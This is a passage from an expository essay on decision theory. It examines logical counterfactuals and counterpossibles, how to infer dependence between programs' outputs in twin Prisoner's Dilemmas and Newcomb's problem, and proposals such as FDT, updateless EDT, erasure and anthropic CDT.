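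Jenny argues in *Counterpossibles in Science* (2018) that these counterpossibles are a serious problem for vacuists. An algorithm is an abstract object, so if there is no algorithm for a problem, there could not have been one. A vacuist must therefore accept that arithmetical truth would be decidable if the validity problem were. But textbooks by Martin Davis, Hartley Rogers and Herbert Enderton use such conditionals to explain computability theory. If all these conditionals were true, every undecidable problem would reduce to every other, and the field would have nothing to study beyond which problems are decidable. Jenny thinks philosophers should not adopt a theory of "if" that deprives an established science of its subject.

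He considers several ways for the vacuist to reinterpret the textbooks. For example, the conditionals might be plain "if ... then" statements. But a true statement of that kind stays true when we add something to its antecedent, whereas these conditionals can become false. For instance, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, but this becomes false if we add to the antecedent that arithmetical truth is decidable.

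These conditionals might instead be about a fantastic but possible machine that completes infinitely many steps in two minutes, taking one minute over the first step, half a minute over the second, and so on. Jenny replies that this reading gives wrong answers. There are two undecidable problems such that solving either would not help to solve the other, but this machine could solve both. A world whose laws allowed the machine to solve one would presumably allow it to solve the other, so this reading would wrongly imply that if one were solvable, the other would be too.

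The vacuist's best option is to say that the conditionals are about being given complete information on a problem, which is possible. Jenny accepts that this identifies the right relation between problems but objects that it gets the order of explanation wrong. His reason is that Rogers relies on his readers' intuitive grasp of "reducible" to show that an earlier technical definition was too narrow. A critical reply, *The counterpossibles of science*, attributes this grasp to a heuristic of reasoning from the antecedent to the consequent while ignoring that the antecedent is impossible. On that view, the conditionals can be informative even if they are all true.

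The reply seems to weaken the claim that vacuism would leave the field without a subject. Mathematicians prove their theorems using the definition with oracles, which contains no counterfactuals, so the theorems would survive if vacuism were correct. But Jenny also shows how to get an ordering of impossible worlds from the mathematics, and this contribution does not depend on that claim. Each of his worlds is, roughly, a collection of problems that count as decidable there, and it must include everything that a program could decide with oracles for problems already in the collection. To reach the nearest world where the validity problem is decidable, we add that problem and everything it would let a program decide. These additions include the halting problem but not arithmetical truth. His worlds all obey classical logic, and he agrees with the vacuists about suppositions that are outright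 contradictions.

A similar treatment might work for the earlier claim that Internet cryptography would fail if P equaled NP. Computer scientists can often prove that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, and the proof is informative even if no fast method exists.

### Changing one fact and stopping the spread

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, 2017) examines how mathematics helps to explain physical events. Some cicadas in North America emerge every 13 years, and one explanation is that a prime-numbered cycle helps them to avoid predators with shorter cycles. On this explanation, the cicadas would not have a 13-year cycle if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. To evaluate such a claim, Baron and colleagues change one mathematical fact, keep as much of the rest of mathematics as they can, and limit how far the change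 spreads. They then work out what would be different in the physical world.

Williamson's argument about 5 + 7 shows why there has to be a limit to how far we carry the change. Suppose that 2 × 6 is 13. Since 2 × 6 is also 6 + 6, which is 12, we get 12 = 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. We can prevent this by giving up the rule that 2 × 6 is the same as 6 + 6, or by keeping the rule and changing the sum 6 + 6. For the cicadas it hardly matters which we choose, because the explanation uses only the factors of 13. The method works well when the consequence we care about is far from the places where we might stop the change.

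### Which outputs change for the twins?

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the consequence we care about is the copy's output, which is as close to the change as it could be. Suppose that both programs in fact return C. There are two obvious candidates for the nearest world where the agent's program returns D:

| Nearest world where the agent's program returns D | Payoff for D | Payoff for C | Better choice |
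|---|---|---|---|
| The copy returns D too | 1 | 2 | Cooperate |
| The copy still returns C | 3 | 2 | Defect |

If the two worlds are equally near, Lewis's rule makes both "the copy would defect" and "the copy would cooperate" false, so the agent has no definite payoff to assign to D. Stalnaker's rule requires one of the worlds to be nearer, but doesn't determine which.

Nolan's condition settles what would have happened if the agent's machine had printed D, but not what would have happened if the agent's program had returned D on this input. It is possible for the machine to print D, for example when a cosmic ray strikes it, and in the nearest worlds where it does, the copy still cooperates, as CDT assumes. But it is impossible for the program to return D on this input, so both candidate worlds are impossible, and the condition doesn't determine which is nearer. Yudkowsky and Soares need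 an answer to this second question. Someone who accepts Nolan's condition can therefore agree with CDT about the machine and still disagree about the program.

Brogaard and Salerno's measure depends on which facts we hold fixed. The copy returns C, and the two programs always return the same output, but we can't keep both facts once we suppose that the agent's program returns D. If we keep the first, only the agent's output changes, whereas if we keep the second, the copy's output changes too. We therefore have to make the choice that we wanted the measure to settle.

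Stratified Counterpossible Logic doesn't make the choice either. If a false claim about a program's output is like squaring the circle, we evaluate it at worlds where logic can fail, and nothing there connects the two outputs. One could instead put such claims in the middle layer, since they conflict with the axioms of arithmetic rather than with logic alone. Logic still holds there, so if the outputs match and one is D, the other is D as well. But that the outputs match is a fact of arithmetic, and such facts can fail in the middle layer.

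Jenny's ordering cannot distinguish the two worlds, although it works well for undecidable problems. Any single output of a program that stops is decidable, so every output we might compare belongs to the lowest level of his hierarchy. He also supposes a different kind of change. An oracle for the halting problem gives correct answers, so supposing that one exists changes only what we can find out, not which programs stop. For the twins, we have to suppose that the answer itself is different.

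Baron and colleagues' method comes closest to what an agent needs, because it changes the answer and then follows the effects. If two machines run the same code and we treat "this code returns C on this input" as a single fact, changing that fact changes what both machines print. If the opponent computes the same function with a different algorithm, we also have to decide whether the change affects that algorithm. We could leave the opponent's calculation as it was and give up the proof that the two algorithms always agree, or keep the proof and change the calculation. Trying to keep as much of mathematics as possible doesn't settle which to choose.

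Williamson's view of counterfactuals might seem to settle the matter for all programs that compute the same function. He holds that counterfactuals are about things themselves, whatever we call them. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so a rocket that would have hit Hesperus would have hit Phosphorus. Likewise, "what the agent's program returns" and "what the copy returns" pick out the same thing, so supposing that one is D means supposing that the other is D.

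Unfortunately, the same reasoning also links the program to opponents that don't depend on it. If the program returns C, then "C" is another name for its output. Supposing that the program returns D then means supposing that C is D, and on that supposition an opponent whose whole program is "return C" would also return D. An agent that expected to change this opponent's output would cooperate with it for no reason. To avoid this, we have to substitute some descriptions of the output for each other but not others, which requires already knowing which outputs should vary together.

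## Where would the arrows between mathematical facts come from?

We need to know which outputs vary together before we can use any of the philosophers' methods on the twins. The arrows in a logical graph are supposed to show this. Yudkowsky and Soares take the arrows as given and regard finding a way to infer them as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

They do think that an agent needs only part of the graph. It has to know how things such as a predictor's forecast would change if its own decision function had a different output, but not what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. People often manage this, because they can notice when someone is predicting them and take that into account. This suggests that usable rules of thumb exist, but it doesn't explain what makes an arrow correct.

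### Arrows from independence

For physical events, the standard method starts from patterns of independence. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, set out its two main assumptions. The causal Markov condition is a general form of the screening-off rule: once we know a variable's direct causes, we learn nothing more about it from other variables that it does not affect. Faithfulness is the assumption that the variables have no independences beyond those the graph implies. A drug would violate faithfulness if it raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it by exactly the same amount by another, because the drug and blood pressure would then look unrelated. But if the strength of each influence is set separately, such an exact cancellation has probability zero.

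Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet, and that the sprinkler runs on a random timer, so it is independent of the rain. If we find the lawn wet and then learn that the sprinkler ran, rain becomes less likely, because we no longer need it to explain the water. If the lawn were instead a cause of both, or a link in a chain between them, rain and the sprinkler would be dependent until we looked at the lawn and independent afterwards. So we can tell, without interfering with the sprinkler or the weather, that both arrows point at the lawn.

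This method needs variables whose values we are unsure of. Two claims A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Once we have proved A, P(A) is 1 and P(A and B) is P(B), so the equation holds whatever B is. If we have refuted A, both sides are 0. Someone who has finished multiplying 678 by 987 will find that the product is independent of everything else. A reasoner who knew all of mathematics would find no dependence among mathematical facts and could draw a graph of them with no arrows.

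### Asking an agent that doesn't know yet

One response is to look for the arrows in the beliefs of an agent that has not worked out the mathematics. Yudkowsky tried a version of this when Drescher asked him what makes another computation depend on the agent's. Under his test, roughly, a computation depends on the agent's decision if the agent can suppose that it decides a certain way and from that infer something new about the computation's output. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher showed that this test produces too many arrows.

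His example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has one module that predicts whether the agent will take one box, and another that checks whether a very remote digit of π is 0. She puts the million in box B if exactly one of the two answers is yes. The agent sees the million but cannot calculate the digit. If it supposes that it takes one box, the first answer is yes, so the digit is not 0. If it supposes that it takes both, the first answer is no, so the digit is 0. By Yudkowsky's test, the digit of π therefore depends on the agent's choice. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it changes the prediction and the digit together, so the box stays full. It expects $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 and takes both. But a remote digit is 0 only about one time in ten, so an agent that chooses this way will find the million about 10% of the time, compared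 with about 90% for an agent that takes one box.

The independence rules handle this case better. Before looking in the box, the agent regards its output and the digit as independent. They become linked only after it sees the box, which depends on both, just as rain and the sprinkler become linked after we see the lawn. So the graph has an arrow from the output to the box and another from the digit to the box, but none between the output and the digit. If the agent then sets its output, leaves the digit alone and forgets what it saw, it takes one box.

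*Operationalizing FDT* proposes finding the arrows from an agent's joint probabilities for the mathematical facts that matter. An agent with limited computing time has to act while unsure of some mathematics, so it should already have these probabilities. We can use them to check which facts are independent given which others, and draw the graph to fit. A twin that has not worked out its own output might give 49% to both copies returning C, 49% to both returning D, and 1% to each kind of mismatch. If the outputs were independent, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 25%, so the outputs are dependent.

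Often, though, the agent already knows facts it would need to be uncertain about, such as the prediction or its own output, before it starts to draw the graph. It then has to recover its earlier ignorance, and its model of the world may have no way to do this, even if the model is adequate for every other purpose. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests that the agent could return to a saved past state, or erase the arguments that led it to the answer. If the agent uses a logical inductor, which updates its probabilities each day as new theorems are proved, it could go back to the probabilities from a day before it knew the fact.

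The graph can depend on the date of the probabilities used to build it. A mathematician in 1980 would probably have treated Fermat's last theorem and the modularity conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves, as unrelated. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the conjecture implies the theorem, so a mathematician in 1990 would have linked them closely. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved enough of the conjecture to settle the theorem. Both are now certain, so they are probabilistically independent again, even though the logical relation between them never changed.

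There may be no day the agent can rewind to that reveals the arrow. The latest day on which it knew neither fact seems the natural choice, since it then knew as much as it could about how the two are related. But suppose someone disguises a copy of the agent's program so well that the agent can run the copy sooner than it can prove that the two programs match. Before it knows the outputs, it has little reason to link them, and by the time it discovers the match, it knows both outputs, so rewinding to an earlier day won't help.

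### Different graphs with the same independences

Even an agent with good probabilities may not be able to tell which graph is right. In Newcomb's problem, for example, three of the nodes are the output of the agent's function (N), the prediction, and the contents of box B. The agent might draw the arrows between them in either of the ways below. In the second row, q is the probability that the box is full.

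| Graph | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| N → prediction → box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| N ← prediction → box | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

Both graphs imply that learning N gives us no more information about the box once we know the prediction, and neither implies any other independence. The same probabilities therefore fit both. But in the first graph the box varies with N, so the agent takes one box, while in the second it doesn't, so the agent takes both boxes. Janzing and Schölkopf give the general rule that two graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have arrows, in either direction, between the same pairs of variables, and arrows from two variables with no arrow between them meet at the same places in both graphs.

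*Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges this problem and offers a partial answer. Real graphs contain many variables, so if one thing does not cause another, some other variable will probably provide evidence of that. For example, suppose the predictor guesses "two boxes" more often when she is tired. If her prediction influenced N, then N would vary with her tiredness. An agent that regards N and her tiredness as independent can therefore rule out the second graph.

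A defender of two-boxing could then propose another graph, in which some hidden fact about the agent's makeup leads to both N and the prediction. In this graph, too, N is independent of the predictor's tiredness, and setting N leaves the box unchanged. To rule out this graph, we have to assume that we have already listed every common cause, as Janzing and Schölkopf do when they state the method. But much of the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers is about whether the agent's output is the common ancestor of the act and the prediction, or only another effect of that ancestor.

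Perfect copies make the arrows even harder to infer. Suppose that a copy's output always equals the agent's, and that a third party responds to one of them. Once we know either output, we learn nothing more about the third party from the other, so we can't tell from the independences which one the third party responds to. This is a failure of faithfulness, caused by the exact match between the outputs. Janzing and Schölkopf note that causal inference often works better when the relations are not deterministic, but decision problems with exact copies and flawless predictors are about as deterministic as possible.

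In a footnote, *Operationalizing FDT* holds that conditional independence is the only part of causality that matters. This view is hard to combine with a do-operator, because the two graphs in the table imply the same conditional independences but recommend different acts. When several graphs fit, the choice between them depends on the intuitive guess that the post's procedure starts from.

### Counting the steps that two proofs share

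The third proposal in *Operationalizing FDT* doesn't require ignorance. It counts two facts as dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their shortest separate proofs combined. Suppose the shortest proof of A has 100 steps, the shortest proof of B has 120, and the shortest proof of both has 150. The separate proofs total 220 steps, 70 more than the joint proof, so A and B count as dependent.

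We can apply this test to facts we have known for years, and it seems to distinguish copies from coincidences. If it takes 100 steps to prove that the agent returns C, it might take only 5 more to prove that its twin does too, by checking that the code is the same. The two proofs would have 200 steps separately and have 105 together, so they share 95. If an opponent's whole program is "return C", we might need only 2 steps to prove what it returns, and a proof about the agent doesn't make this any shorter. These two proofs share nothing, so the test correctly finds no link.

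The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object instead of a probability distribution. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The mutual information of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. Janzing and Schölkopf use this quantity to infer causes from single objects, without any statistics. If two long texts have a lot of information in common, one author probably drew on the other, or both drew on a third. Their algorithmic Markov condition states that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares no further information with anything it does not affect.

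We can use the same invented numbers to show how a condition of this kind would produce a graph. Suppose the 70 shared steps prove a lemma, L. Someone who already has L needs another 30 steps to prove A, 50 to prove B and 80 to prove both. Since 30 + 50 = 80, the proofs of A and B share no further steps once we have L. The lemma screens off A from B, just as the product of 678 and 987 screens off the displays of two calculators from each other.

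The original measure would not work on the agents' outputs. C and D are single letters, and a very short program can print either, so two such outputs share almost no information. One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples shows that they were measuring something other than subjunctive dependence. If two people each write down the same string of 1,000 binary digits, and the digits are those of π, the match is poor evidence that the two share a history, such as having agreed on the string beforehand. A short program can print the digits, so the strings' mutual information is low. For Yudkowsky and Soares, however, two people who both calculate π are a clear case of subjunctive dependence. Counting the steps of proofs gives the result they want, because proving what the digits are takes many steps even though the rule for them is short.

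Janzing and Schölkopf prove that several ways of stating their condition are equivalent, but they rely on properties of shortest programs. To carry the result over to proofs, someone would have to show that proofs have similar properties. *Operationalizing FDT* also suggests using heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without establishing it, because people are often confident of mathematical claims that nobody has proved. It does not define how to measure what two of these arguments share.

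A commenter on the post pointed out that dependence can also be negative, meaning that each claim makes the other less likely and P(A and B) is less than P(A) × P(B). Shared proof length cannot show this. We can always prove both claims by writing one proof after the other, so the joint proof never has to be longer than the two separate proofs together, except perhaps by a line to combine them. But agents do meet negative dependence. Suppose an opponent does the opposite of the agent in nine games out of ten and copies it in the tenth, and that in this game both return C. Before anyone did the calculation, learning that the agent returns C would have made it less likely that the opponent does too. The proofs of what they return could at most show that the two facts are connected.

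Even without negative dependence, the agent needs to know more than whether a connection exists. An opponent that always reverses the agent's output may share nearly as many steps with the agent as one that always copies it. The agent should defect against the first and cooperate with the second. Proof length might justify drawing an arrow in both cases, but the rule that goes with the arrow has to come from somewhere else, such as the opponent's code.

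The result also depends on the axioms. Adding the lemma L to them doesn't change which theorems we can prove, but A now takes about 30 steps, B about 50 and both together about 80, so the number of shared steps falls from 70 to 0. Kolmogorov complexity has a milder form of this problem. The length of the shortest program varies with the programming language, but the difference between any two languages stays below a limit that is the same for all strings, so the choice of language is unimportant for very long ones. An agent facing one decision, however, is always dealing with particular facts. For particular objects, Janzing and Schölkopf accept that the amount of shared information that counts as significant depends on the context.

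### Which way the arrows point

Sharing is symmetric, so it can't give an arrow a direction. The proofs of A and B have 70 steps in common, whichever proof we start from. The order in which we prove them doesn't give a direction either. Proving A and then B takes 100 + 50 steps, and proving B and then A takes 120 + 30, so the total is 150 both ways.

Yet *Operationalizing FDT* starts from the intuition that dependence between mathematical facts has a direction. In one of its examples, the effect is the fact that a positive power of 3 (3, 9, 27 and so on) and a positive power of 5 (5, 25, 125 and so on) differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. It seems natural to say that there are two cases partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but odd to say that 27 − 25 = 2 because there are two cases.

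Research on ordinary causes suggests one way to find a direction. Janzing and Schölkopf describe a particle that starts at a position z and takes a series of steps, each time moving right with probability q and otherwise left. To describe this forwards, we give z and then a rule for the steps, which contains only q. To describe it backwards, we start with the probabilities of the final positions, which depend on both z and q, and then give a rule for stepping back, which contains z again. The backward description uses the same information twice, which suggests that forwards is the true direction.

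*Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) states the general postulate behind this. If a graph shows the true causes, the shortest description of the joint probabilities describes separately how each variable depends on its direct causes. The paper also reports the objection that nobody can fully determine the joint probabilities, which makes the postulate hard to test. An agent unsure of some mathematics could at least look up its own probabilities, but these would partly reflect the order in which it happened to learn things. Using them would also bring back the requirement that the agent be uncertain about the facts, which counting proof steps was meant to avoid.

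Another option is to treat direction as basic. We can say that one fact "derives" another if the second is true because of the first. For example, 17 is prime because no whole number between 1 and 17 divides it. If 2 divided 17, 17 would not be prime, but if 17 were not prime, 2 + 2 would presumably still be 4. To give the relation the shape of a causal graph, we can require it to be irreflexive (no fact derives itself), asymmetric (if A derives B, then B does not derive A) and transitive (if A derives B and B derives C, then A derives C). To suppose that a fact is different, we change it and the facts it derives, and leave the rest of mathematics as it was.

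These conditions prevent loops, but they don't determine which facts derive which. A relation in which no fact derives another would satisfy all three. We can't just say that A derives B whenever B can be proved from A, because proofs often run in both directions. The principle of induction is that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. The least-number principle is that if any whole number has a property, there is a smallest one that has it. Given the other usual axioms for the whole numbers, we can prove either principle from the other. One textbook might take induction as an axiom and prove the least-number principle, while another does the reverse. The two books would contain the same theorems, but the arrow between the principles would point in opposite directions, and the asymmetry condition doesn't allow both. Simple sums raise the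 same question, since we can get 12 from 5 + 7 or 5 from 12 − 7.

For programs, the order in which the steps run can sometimes give us a firmer basis for arrows than a choice of axioms. If a predictor runs the agent's program and then returns the result, the agent's output comes first, so we can draw an arrow from it to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent needs this kind of arrow. But in Slepnev's game the order is reversed, because the agent simulates the human before it chooses its own number. Under this rule, the arrow runs from the human's number to the agent's, so the agent treats the human's 9 as fixed and settles for $1.

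The order of work gives no arrow between the twins' outputs, because each machine runs its own copy and neither program runs the other. It also gives no arrow between an agent and a predictor who proves what the agent will do without simulating it. In both cases, the two outputs need a common ancestor, a node for the function they compute. If the programs are not identical, we again have to decide which of them that node should cover.

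## Can an agent decide well without logical counterfactuals?

Nobody has a general way to tell which programs' outputs should vary together, so it would help if an agent could decide well without knowing this. Several writers think it can. Some have the agent suppose something possible instead of something impossible, and others keep causal decision theory but change what the agent believes about where it is. These proposals handle many of the standard cases, but most need some information about dependence at a later step.

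### Supposing that one is a different agent

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he advised a journal not to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's paper without major revisions. He did not see why their agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition is possible even if the agent will choose B, because some possible agents choose A. Those agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't think that matters.

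In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the agent before filling the boxes. If the agent had been a one-boxer, the predictor would have studied a one-boxer and probably put the million in box B. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same values as in FDT, and the agent doesn't have to suppose anything impossible. Schwarz offers this as an improvement to FDT, but he rejects the theory and would take both boxes himself.

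The change avoids some technical problems. An agent that supposes a false output for FDT presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, even though they imply that FDT does not give that output. Being certain of both the axioms and the false output breaks the laws of probability, and Schwarz doubts that theorems which assume those laws still apply to such an agent. It is also unclear whether a different output in one decision problem would mean different outputs in others. If so, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

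Supposing a different output for FDT also changes the choices of other people who followed it. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have a child. He knows a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no child", he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have the child. If he instead supposes only that he himself is the kind of man who has no children, his father's choice stays the same, and he can avoid the misery.

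Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar change because the predictor has predicted the agent's real function, so the agent would still have to suppose something impossible. This is a good argument against an agent that imagines swapping its function at the moment of choice. It is weaker if the agent imagines that it was always different, since the predictor would then, by ordinary cause and effect, have studied a different agent.

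The proposal fails where no such causal route exists. If a programmer wrote one program and copied it, supposing that the original was different changes both copies. If two strangers wrote the same program independently, supposing that one of them wrote something else does not change the other's program, so the agent defects. An agent that sets its physical "innards" has the same limit. The agent also has to decide how far back the difference goes. If the man in Schwarz's example inherited his way of deciding, a version of him who has no children might have had a father who decided differently too.

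### Code that depends on the policy

A related proposal treats an agent's source code as dependent on its policy, the rule that maps everything it might observe to what it does. Suppose a robot has read its own source code, A, and turns left. Later it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A returns "left". A world in which A returned "right" is therefore impossible. On this proposal, the robot should conclude that if it had turned right, its code would have been some other code, B, and it would have read B instead of A.

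Spurious proofs are then harmless. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent might prove that code A takes the $5. The proof no longer makes every claim about taking the $10 true, because an agent that takes the $10 does not have code A. Supposing that the agent takes the $10 contradicts nothing it holds fixed, so it doesn't need to play chicken with the universe.

But if the robot's code had been B, something would have led its programmers to write B instead. The difference must ultimately come from other initial conditions, laws of physics or chance events. A world with such a past may differ from ours in ways that affect the payoffs.

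Suppose an agent has often chosen between a left door that pays $10 and a right door that pays $5. It considers the possible worlds in which its program takes the right door despite all this experience. Say 10% of these worlds are so unusual that the right door pays $100, and in the rest it pays $5. The agent then values the right door at 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $5 = $14.50, so it takes that door and gets $5.

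A defender can answer that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, since they require us to imagine that a program which maximises money takes the door it knows to be worse. If we saw a program do this, we would conclude that it was not maximising money. That inference is sensible when we are watching a program, but the agent wants to know what is behind the right door in its own world.

One could keep code A and make the smallest change to it, a single exception for the present situation. The rest of the world then stays much the same, and the right door pays $5. For the twins, we also have to say when the exception was added. If the programmer added it before copying the code, both twins defect. If she added it afterwards, only one does. Both versions are possible, and choosing between them brings back the disagreement between FDT and CDT.

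### Denying that there is an answer

Counterfactual nonrealism holds that there are only the acts an agent performs and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent does not know what it will do before it acts, so it can look for plain "if ... then" statements that connect each act to a result, and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. Proof-based UDT works this way. Once the agent has worked out which act it will take, the statements about the other acts are trivially true because their "if" parts are false, but it no longer needs them.

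This view needs no impossible worlds, but it leaves the agent open to spurious proofs. To block them, the agent probably has to play chicken, which the troll at the bridge can punish. The view also makes it hard to criticise anyone's choices. An observer who has already worked out what a program returns can make only trivial statements about its other options, and these cannot show that it chose badly.

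Another version replaces the "if ... then" statements with conditional probabilities and treats these as basic, instead of defining them as ratios of probabilities. Schwarz points out that many philosophers, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have held that a conditional probability can be defined even when its condition has probability zero. An agent could then be certain that it will take the $10 and still expect $5 if it takes the other bill. Supporters think this deals with both the five-and-ten problem and the troll.

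An agent may treat conditional probabilities as basic, but this removes a constraint. Under the usual definition, the agent's other beliefs determine the probabilities conditional on any act it might perform. If conditional probabilities are basic, those beliefs put very little constraint on the ones for acts the agent is certain not to perform. Someone has to supply these probabilities, which for the twins means specifying what the copy does if the agent defects.

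### Erasing part of what one knows

Chris Leong argues that logical counterfactuals come from the agent's knowledge. He illustrates this in *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* with two players who each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 will choose A. Someone tells Player 2 either that she will inevitably make the same choice as Player 1 or that Player 1 will definitely choose A. She chooses A in either case, so both statements are true.

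The physical situation is the same in both cases except for what Player 2 hears, but she treats Player 1's choice as varying with hers after the first message and as fixed after the second. Leong concludes that the dependence is more about her state of knowledge than about the world. If she heard both messages, only one choice would be consistent with what she knew, and she would have nothing to decide.

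The example relies on payoffs that make both messages lead to the same act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who hears that the choices will match cooperates, and one who hears that the other will cooperate defects. In the second case the choices don't match, so the first message would have been false, and the two messages describe different situations. If "inevitably" in the first message means that the choices would match whatever Player 2 did, the message also already contains a counterfactual. It would then be false of a program that always returns A, which matches her in this game but would not have matched her if she had chosen B.

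In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong distinguishes two ways of imagining a different act. A "raw counterfactual" is a complete and consistent alternative to the actual world. A "decision counterfactual" changes the act by surgery on a causal model and leaves the past unchanged, so that someone who has always been a defector suddenly cooperates. Leong regards the surgery as a useful shortcut because a full alternative history would usually give the same payoff, but the shortcut fails when the past contains a predictor.

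Sometimes an agent knows so much that only one act is consistent with its knowledge. In that case, Leong has the agent erase some of its knowledge until several worlds are consistent with what remains. For example, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million must be a one-boxer. If it erases what it saw, two kinds of agent are possible again, a one-boxer that sees a full box and takes $1,000,000 and a two-boxer that sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000. The one-boxer does better, so Leong endorses one-boxing.

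In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest at p = 0, so it takes the $10 without exploring at random. Leong thinks playing chicken is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do.

Leong later described a weakness in this account in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. Three assumptions conflict for an agent that takes both boxes when it sees a full one: the agent sees the million, the predictor puts the million there only if she expects one-boxing, and she is never wrong. Leong now relaxes the first assumption to say that either the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates it seeing one. He accepts that this choice rests on social convention rather than mathematics.

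This is a large concession, because the advice depends on the convention. If we keep the first two assumptions and relax the third, the agent that takes both boxes sees a full box because the predictor made a mistake, and it leaves with $1,001,000. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, as followers of CDT say.

Erasure also needs a list of connections. To build a consistent world, Leong replaces the agent's function with a similar one that gives a different output, and makes the same replacement in every process that subjunctively depends on it. He has not said how similar the new function must be. If two programs are alike but not identical, we would already have to know whether to make the replacement in the second as well.

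### Conditioning from an early standpoint

Updateless EDT avoids both surgery and erasure by choosing a policy in advance. Let N be the output of the agent's algorithm, now understood as a whole policy π. The agent uses the probabilities it had before making any observations. The two updateless theories then score policies as follows:

Updateless EDT: E[U | N = π]

FDT, in its updateless form: E[U | do(N = π)]

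Deciding from the early standpoint avoids some well-known mistakes of ordinary EDT. The updateless agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and ignores the letter about termites, as does an agent that forgets its observations.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* gives a further reason to prefer conditioning. Real agents can at best approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably approximate it in different ways. In the graph, arrows run from the ideal theory's output to each agent's output, but no arrow connects the two agents. An FDT agent defects because setting its own output doesn't change the other agent's. Conditioning on its own output can give an agent evidence about the ideal theory's output, and through that about the other agent's.

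Suppose each of two agents independently does what the ideal theory recommends 90% of the time, and one of them thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. If this agent conditions on cooperating, the other cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it conditions on defecting, the probability is 0.18. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36. If the agent instead treats its choice as setting only its own output, the other has a 50% chance of cooperating either way, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 2.

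A defender of FDT could say that the two approximations might be identical, but the post argues that this is very unlikely because there are so many ways to approximate a theory. The defender could also place the agent's node at the ideal theory, so that setting it affects both agents. The post considers a similar idea but leaves open whether an agent that imperfectly follows an ideal can really claim to set the ideal's output.

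The advantage of conditioning shrinks as the agent learns more. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and everything else stays the same. If it conditions on defecting, the most likely explanation is that its own approximation went wrong, so the other agent still has about an 83% chance of cooperating, compared with about 90% if the agent conditions on cooperating.

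| Agent's confidence that the ideal recommends C | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| 99% | 1.80 | 2.67 |

So an agent that is nearly sure the ideal theory cooperates would itself defect. To keep cooperating, it has to reason from what it knew before it learned what the ideal theory recommends. It must be updateless about mathematics as well as observations, and nobody has found a good way to do this.

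Updateless EDT and FDT also differ where a correlation exists from the start. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on the output of its function. A simple EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that it has the lesion, so it abstains. Choosing a policy before observing anything doesn't obviously help, since a policy of smoking may already be evidence of the lesion.

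Defenders of EDT reply that an agent with the lesion may notice its own craving, after which smoking adds no further evidence that it has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a version of EDT built on this idea smokes, but add that it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Operationalizing FDT* leaves open whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could ever face the lesion problem, and whether EDT is specific enough to give an answer.

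The two theories differ in the same way on the troll bridge problem, which is a logical version of the lesion problem, and on the proof that you will either burn $10 or die soon.

### Being unsure whether one is the simulation

CDT can recommend one-boxing without any change to the theory if the agent thinks it might be inside the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea extends. "Ex ante" means judged from before the problem begins.

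Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation, and the agent assigns probability one half to being the simulated copy. If it is the copy, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is the real agent, choosing one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The agent can reach this answer by considering only the ordinary effects of its act, but it must care about the money the real agent receives even if it is the copy.

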